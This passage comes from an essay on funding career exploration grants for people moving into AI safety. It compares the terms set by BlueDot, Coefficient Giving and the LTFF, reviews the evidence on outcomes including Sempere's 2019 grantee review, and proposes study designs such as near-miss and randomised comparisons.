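BlueDot's 84 career transition grants average about $63,000 and range from $20,000 to $200,000. Their terms are much stricter than any the LTFF described in its reports. Before starting, grantees set milestones, which can be outputs, tests or decision points. Each week they send a brief update on what they have produced, what evidence they have gathered and how their thinking has changed. They also talk regularly with a BlueDot contact about whether to continue, change or narrow the plan, and they write a short report at the end. Grantees who find a full-time job have to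 return whatever is left of the grant. If the engineer had $52,500 for six months and found a job after four, they would return about $17,500.

Coefficient Giving sets fewer conditions. CDTF grantees must report any other income they receive during the grant, and Coefficient Giving may then change the grant's amount or length. A Coefficient Giving staff member described the grants as one-off by default and usually shorter than a year, and guessed that most recipients find paid work within that time. A critic in the same discussion advised people not to quit a job for one year of funding, because career changes often take longer. An explorer with a single grant may also spend all of it on a first test that fails.

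The programme allows grantees to change their plans. Bryce Cai planned to work through introductory projects in several areas of technical AI safety, but took an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, when one came up. Coefficient Giving supported the switch. BlueDot also expects plans to change, so its milestones need not commit grantees to their original idea.

The LTFF sometimes asked for specific results as well. Philip Quirke's $61,000 grant for a six-month move into AI safety listed a paper and software tools as deliverables. Bart Bussmann, who spent two months testing whether alignment research suited him, was to write a reflection on the process. A reflection suits an exploration grant better than a paper does, because the grantee can complete it even after deciding to leave the field.

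If a weekly update takes an hour to write, six months of them take a grantee less than a week of full-time work. Updates can also improve the exploration, since someone studying alone may not notice that a test is going badly. They take up more of the funder's time. The LTFF made about twenty grants a month in 2022 and early 2023. If each had lasted six months, about 120 would have been running at any time, and reading their updates for ten minutes each would have taken twenty hours a week, which managers with other full-time jobs could not have spared.

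The greater drawback for the grantee is that it becomes harder to be candid. The contact who hears the engineer's doubts also helps decide whether the plan continues, so the engineer has a reason to sound more confident than they are, and to choose work that looks good in an update over slow reading or conversations that may lead nowhere. BlueDot reduces this problem by asking grantees how their thinking has changed, so that a change of mind counts as progress.

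The rule on unspent money works against this. BlueDot applies it when a grantee finds a job or their circumstances change, which could include deciding to leave the field. An engineer who concluded after two months that neither research nor policy suited them might then have to return $35,000 with no job to go back to. Waiting until the sixth month to say so would be safer for the engineer but would cost the funder four months of pay. Letting such grantees keep a month or two of living costs while they look for work would give them much less reason to wait.

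## What is known about the results

Suppose an engineer uses a grant to spend six months comparing research with policy, concludes that neither is a good fit and returns to an ordinary software job. If the conclusion is right, the grant was useful, but anyone who looked the engineer up two years later would be unable to tell whether the six months had been useful or wasted.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and call the grant a success because the engineer is working at an AI safety organisation two years later, even if the engineer would have got the same job without it. Avoiding both mistakes requires information about people's decisions and their alternatives, and funders have published very little of either.

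### A review of the LTFF's early grants

The most careful public attempt to check results is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). Sempere, an outside researcher, assessed 23 grants from the LTFF's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each grant on Google and two online forums, and judged whether it had achieved its purpose. He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

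| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. Sempere gives a success rate of 30 to 40% in his text, which is lower than his table supports, and he doesn't explain the difference. The six grants with very little information create a bigger uncertainty, because the success rate would be 74% if all six succeeded. Those six averaged about $48,000, compared with about $30,000 for the others.

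At least some grantees with no visible results may have produced work. When Sempere followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He had at first been inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure.

Even results that are easy to count can be hard to interpret. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, averaged about 20,000 views per video when the LTFF gave him $39,000. The videos he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but he thought its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he considered hard to measure.

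Sempere's categories also don't measure how much good a grant did, because a grant that beat low expectations may have done less good than one that fell short of high ones. He found the success rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk, since a few very good grants can make up for many failures. One reader's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk, and the table isn't enough to tell whether it was.

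The review covers grants of every kind, and Sempere counted only one for upskilling, so it is only indirect evidence about exploration. The most relevant finding is that grantees did significantly better if they had already done the kind of work they proposed. Sempere thought this might favour funding people after they have pursued a direction unpaid and shown they can do it, though he noted that this has drawbacks. An obvious one is that some people cannot afford to work unpaid. The finding is also weak evidence about whether exploration works, because a review based on visible output favours people who already know how to produce it.

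Sempere published his full reasoning for only two grants, so donors can't check most of his ratings. He thought most grantees had taken reasonable risks, and a negative public review, which might also be wrong, could harm them. He shared the rest of his reasoning with some of the LTFF's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful.

### An evaluation that never appeared

Sempere was surprised that neither the LTFF nor any of its large donors had done something similar. In 2022 another critic pointed out that EA Funds had received about $50 million in donations and had never published an assessment of its past grants.

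A reader of the LTFF's April 2023 report asked what fraction of upskilling grantees were doing valuable work in their subject several years later. Someone answering for the fund replied that it was evaluating past grants, especially those for upskilling, and hoped to share data within a few months. The fund wanted outside groups to do most of the evaluation, to reduce bias. Its own quick checks had suggested that the grants often helped people move into useful work, sometimes in a different area from the one they had studied.

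The LTFF does not appear to have published the evaluation before closing in 2026, and its managers did not mention it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Lack of time is a likely reason, since one manager wrote elsewhere that better public retrospectives would be among their top priorities if they had fewer other responsibilities.

The LTFF's outgoing lead wrote in the announcement that the successor fund has a new name because the LTFF's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and the new team should build its own. If that is right, donors would learn little about the new managers from a late evaluation, but it could still help them judge whether grants to undecided people are a good idea.

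The closest thing to the promised evaluation is a check that Caleb Parikh made around autumn 2025. In a comment collected in *All of calebp's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that he had looked up about 18 people who had received early-career grants from the LTFF, and that at least 14 were doing work clearly relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or global catastrophic risks. He could not quickly work out what the other four were doing, but he had spent only about 20 minutes on the check.

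Parikh treated the result as moderate evidence against the worry that effective altruism attracts many people who never find a useful place in it, but he did not think it should change other people's minds much. Someone replied that LTFF grantees were the most persistent and accomplished applicants, and so the least likely to end up without a place. This is a serious objection, since the fund chose people it expected to do well. The sample of 18 is also small. Even if Parikh picked it at random, which he does not say, the share of all early-career grantees doing relevant work could be from about 55% to 91%.

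There also seems to be no public survey of people who received CDTF grants or BlueDot's career transition grants. BlueDot Impact is well placed to run one, because it may ask grantees for a follow-up after their final report.

### The careers Coefficient Giving describes

Coefficient Giving has published short accounts of four CDTF recipients, and all four went on to work on risks from AI or biotechnology. Alexandra Souly left a software engineering job at Microsoft for a master's degree in machine learning, and now tests advanced models for signs of misalignment at the UK AI Security Institute. Robi Rahman worked as a data scientist at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI development, before joining the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic AI risk. Both had already decided to work on AI safety, so their grants were more for upskilling than for exploration.

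Cecil Abungu's first grant, awarded in early 2020, is a better example of exploration. Abungu had specialised in constitutional law and used the grant to spend a year learning about AI governance, six months at each of two research groups. A second grant supported a PhD on law and AI at Cambridge.

Bryce Cai, who had an open-ended grant, replaced his original plan with an internship at SecureBio, where he developed a test of how well AI agents can design proteins with biological software. SecureBio then offered him a full-time job. A grant tied to his original projects might have made it harder to accept the internship. However, Coefficient Giving does not say whether SecureBio would have made the same offer if Cai had been looking for work without a grant.

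These accounts are examples of what can happen after a grant, but we can't tell from them how often it happens. The funder chose them, and none describes someone who tried the field and left. They also cover only four people, probably a small fraction of those who shared the $7.5 million that Good Ventures reports.

### What the grant itself changed

Cai's estimate that the grant saved him several months is a smaller claim than saying that it caused his move into AI safety. The difference matters a great deal, as another example with invented figures shows. Suppose that well-matched safety work is worth 10 units a year, the engineer's old job is worth 2, and the engineer has twenty years of work left. Leaving aside the cost of the grant:

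| What the grant did | Gain | In the field two years later? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the engineer would have moved at the same time anyway | 0 | Yes |
| Brought the move forward by six months | 4 | Yes |
| Led the engineer to research worth 10 a year instead of policy work worth 7 | 60 | Yes |
| Caused a move that the engineer would never have made | 160 | Yes |
| Saved the engineer from three years in a safety job worth nothing | 6 | No |

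The figures for a change of direction and for a move caused by the grant are upper limits, because the engineer might have found the better path a few years later without help. Even so, a count of people working in the field would be the same whether the gain was 160 or 0, and the useful decision to stay out would count as a failure.

By Cai's own estimate, his grant belongs in the "brought forward" row. The switch to SecureBio may also have been a change of direction worth much more than a few months, or even a change for the worse if the work he first planned would have suited him better.

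Attempts to separate these effects usually depend on asking people what they would have done. The team behind a 2022 course on AI alignment looked up its 342 participants about two years later and found 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety, compared with 18 at the start. Using a survey and the career plans in people's applications, the team concluded that most of a group of 20 participants would not have entered the field without the course. Another 85 had already wanted to enter it, and the team thought the course had helped them do so sooner or more effectively. If exploration grants work similarly, most of their apparent successes will be people who already wanted to enter the field.

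*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Laura Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites a survey by MATS, a mentoring programme, in which 30% of former participants said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. Exploration grantees may be equally motivated, but those without savings could still need the money.

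If the engineer takes a job that someone equally good would otherwise have filled, the field gains little, even if the engineer would never have entered it without the grant. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. Exploration may therefore help most when it leads people away from crowded junior research jobs. A useful evaluation would record what kind of work people chose as well as whether they stayed in the field.

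### How a study could separate these effects

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined what 17 talent programmes had published about their results. None had compared participants with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey they based their claims on. BlueDot, for example, states that 25% of its course graduates take "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define such roles or say how many graduates the figure is based on. Coefficient Giving found in August 2026 that career organisations seeking its funding varied widely in how they monitored outcomes, and it was considering an internal project on the problem.

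Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got into a programme with those who narrowly missed. Selectors can't reliably judge small differences between applicants, so the two groups should be similar apart from who got in. Researchers have used this method to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator.

The LTFF's records may be unusually well suited to comparing similar applicants who did and didn't get grants, because the fund scored applicants most carefully near its threshold. When the threshold rose in November 2022, applicants with an average score of 2.3 went from likely to be funded to likely to be rejected. A researcher could compare the careers of people with such scores who applied before the change with those who applied after it. Some of the difference might come from the collapse of FTX that month, which also affected jobs and other funding.

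Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety after eighteen months as the main measure of success. This makes sense for a research fellowship but would not work for exploration grants, because it counts every decision to leave as a failure. A single check at eighteen months also can't show whether a grant caused a move or only made it happen sooner.

A study of exploration grants should therefore begin before the funding decision. Each applicant would write down the options they were considering, how likely they thought they were to choose each one, and what they would do if they were turned down. Researchers would follow grantees and rejected applicants for four or five years. If more grantees than rejected applicants worked in the field after one year but the gap had closed by the fourth, the grants mostly helped people enter the field sooner. If the gap remained, some grantees had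 probably entered the field because of the grant. If grantees departed from their written plans more often than rejected applicants did, that would indicate that the grants had changed some people's direction.

Researchers need to set rules in advance for when leaving the field counts as a success. Otherwise a funder could call every result a success by saying that people who entered the field had found their place and people who left had learned that it was not for them. A reasonable rule would count leaving as a success if the person had seriously tried the work and still stood by the decision two years later, but not if they left because the money ran out. The assessors should not know who received a grant, because some rejected applicants will reach an equally sound decision in their spare time, without funding.

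Near-miss comparisons have weaknesses too. Rejection may discourage people, which would make the grants look better than they are, or rejected applicants may get money from another funder, which would make the grants look worse. Someone who runs courses for another training organisation objected that its programme exists mainly for its three best participants, and that the method provides no information about them. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. The objection is weaker for exploration grants, because many applicants were close to the LTFF's bar.

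Choosing at random among applicants near the bar would give a more reliable comparison. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, opposed doing this there. He thought AI might match human abilities within a few years, so even slightly worse choices could be harmful. He also pointed out that mentors choose the participants and volunteer their time. Exploration grants don't usually depend on mentors in this way. A funder that can't afford to support everyone near the bar has to reject some of them anyway, so choosing among them at random might make its selections only slightly worse.

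The harder problem is getting a large enough sample. Suppose that 60% of grantees and 45% of rejected applicants reached a good outcome, meaning they either entered the field or left it for sound reasons. A study would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. BlueDot has made only 84 career transition grants, and the LTFF made about a dozen exploration grants in sixteen months, so several funders would have to pool their applicants and agree on what to measure. Money is less of an obstacle. One commenter on the LTFF suggested spending 2% of grant money on outside evaluation, which would have come to about $150,000 for the CDTF grants of 2022 to 2025.
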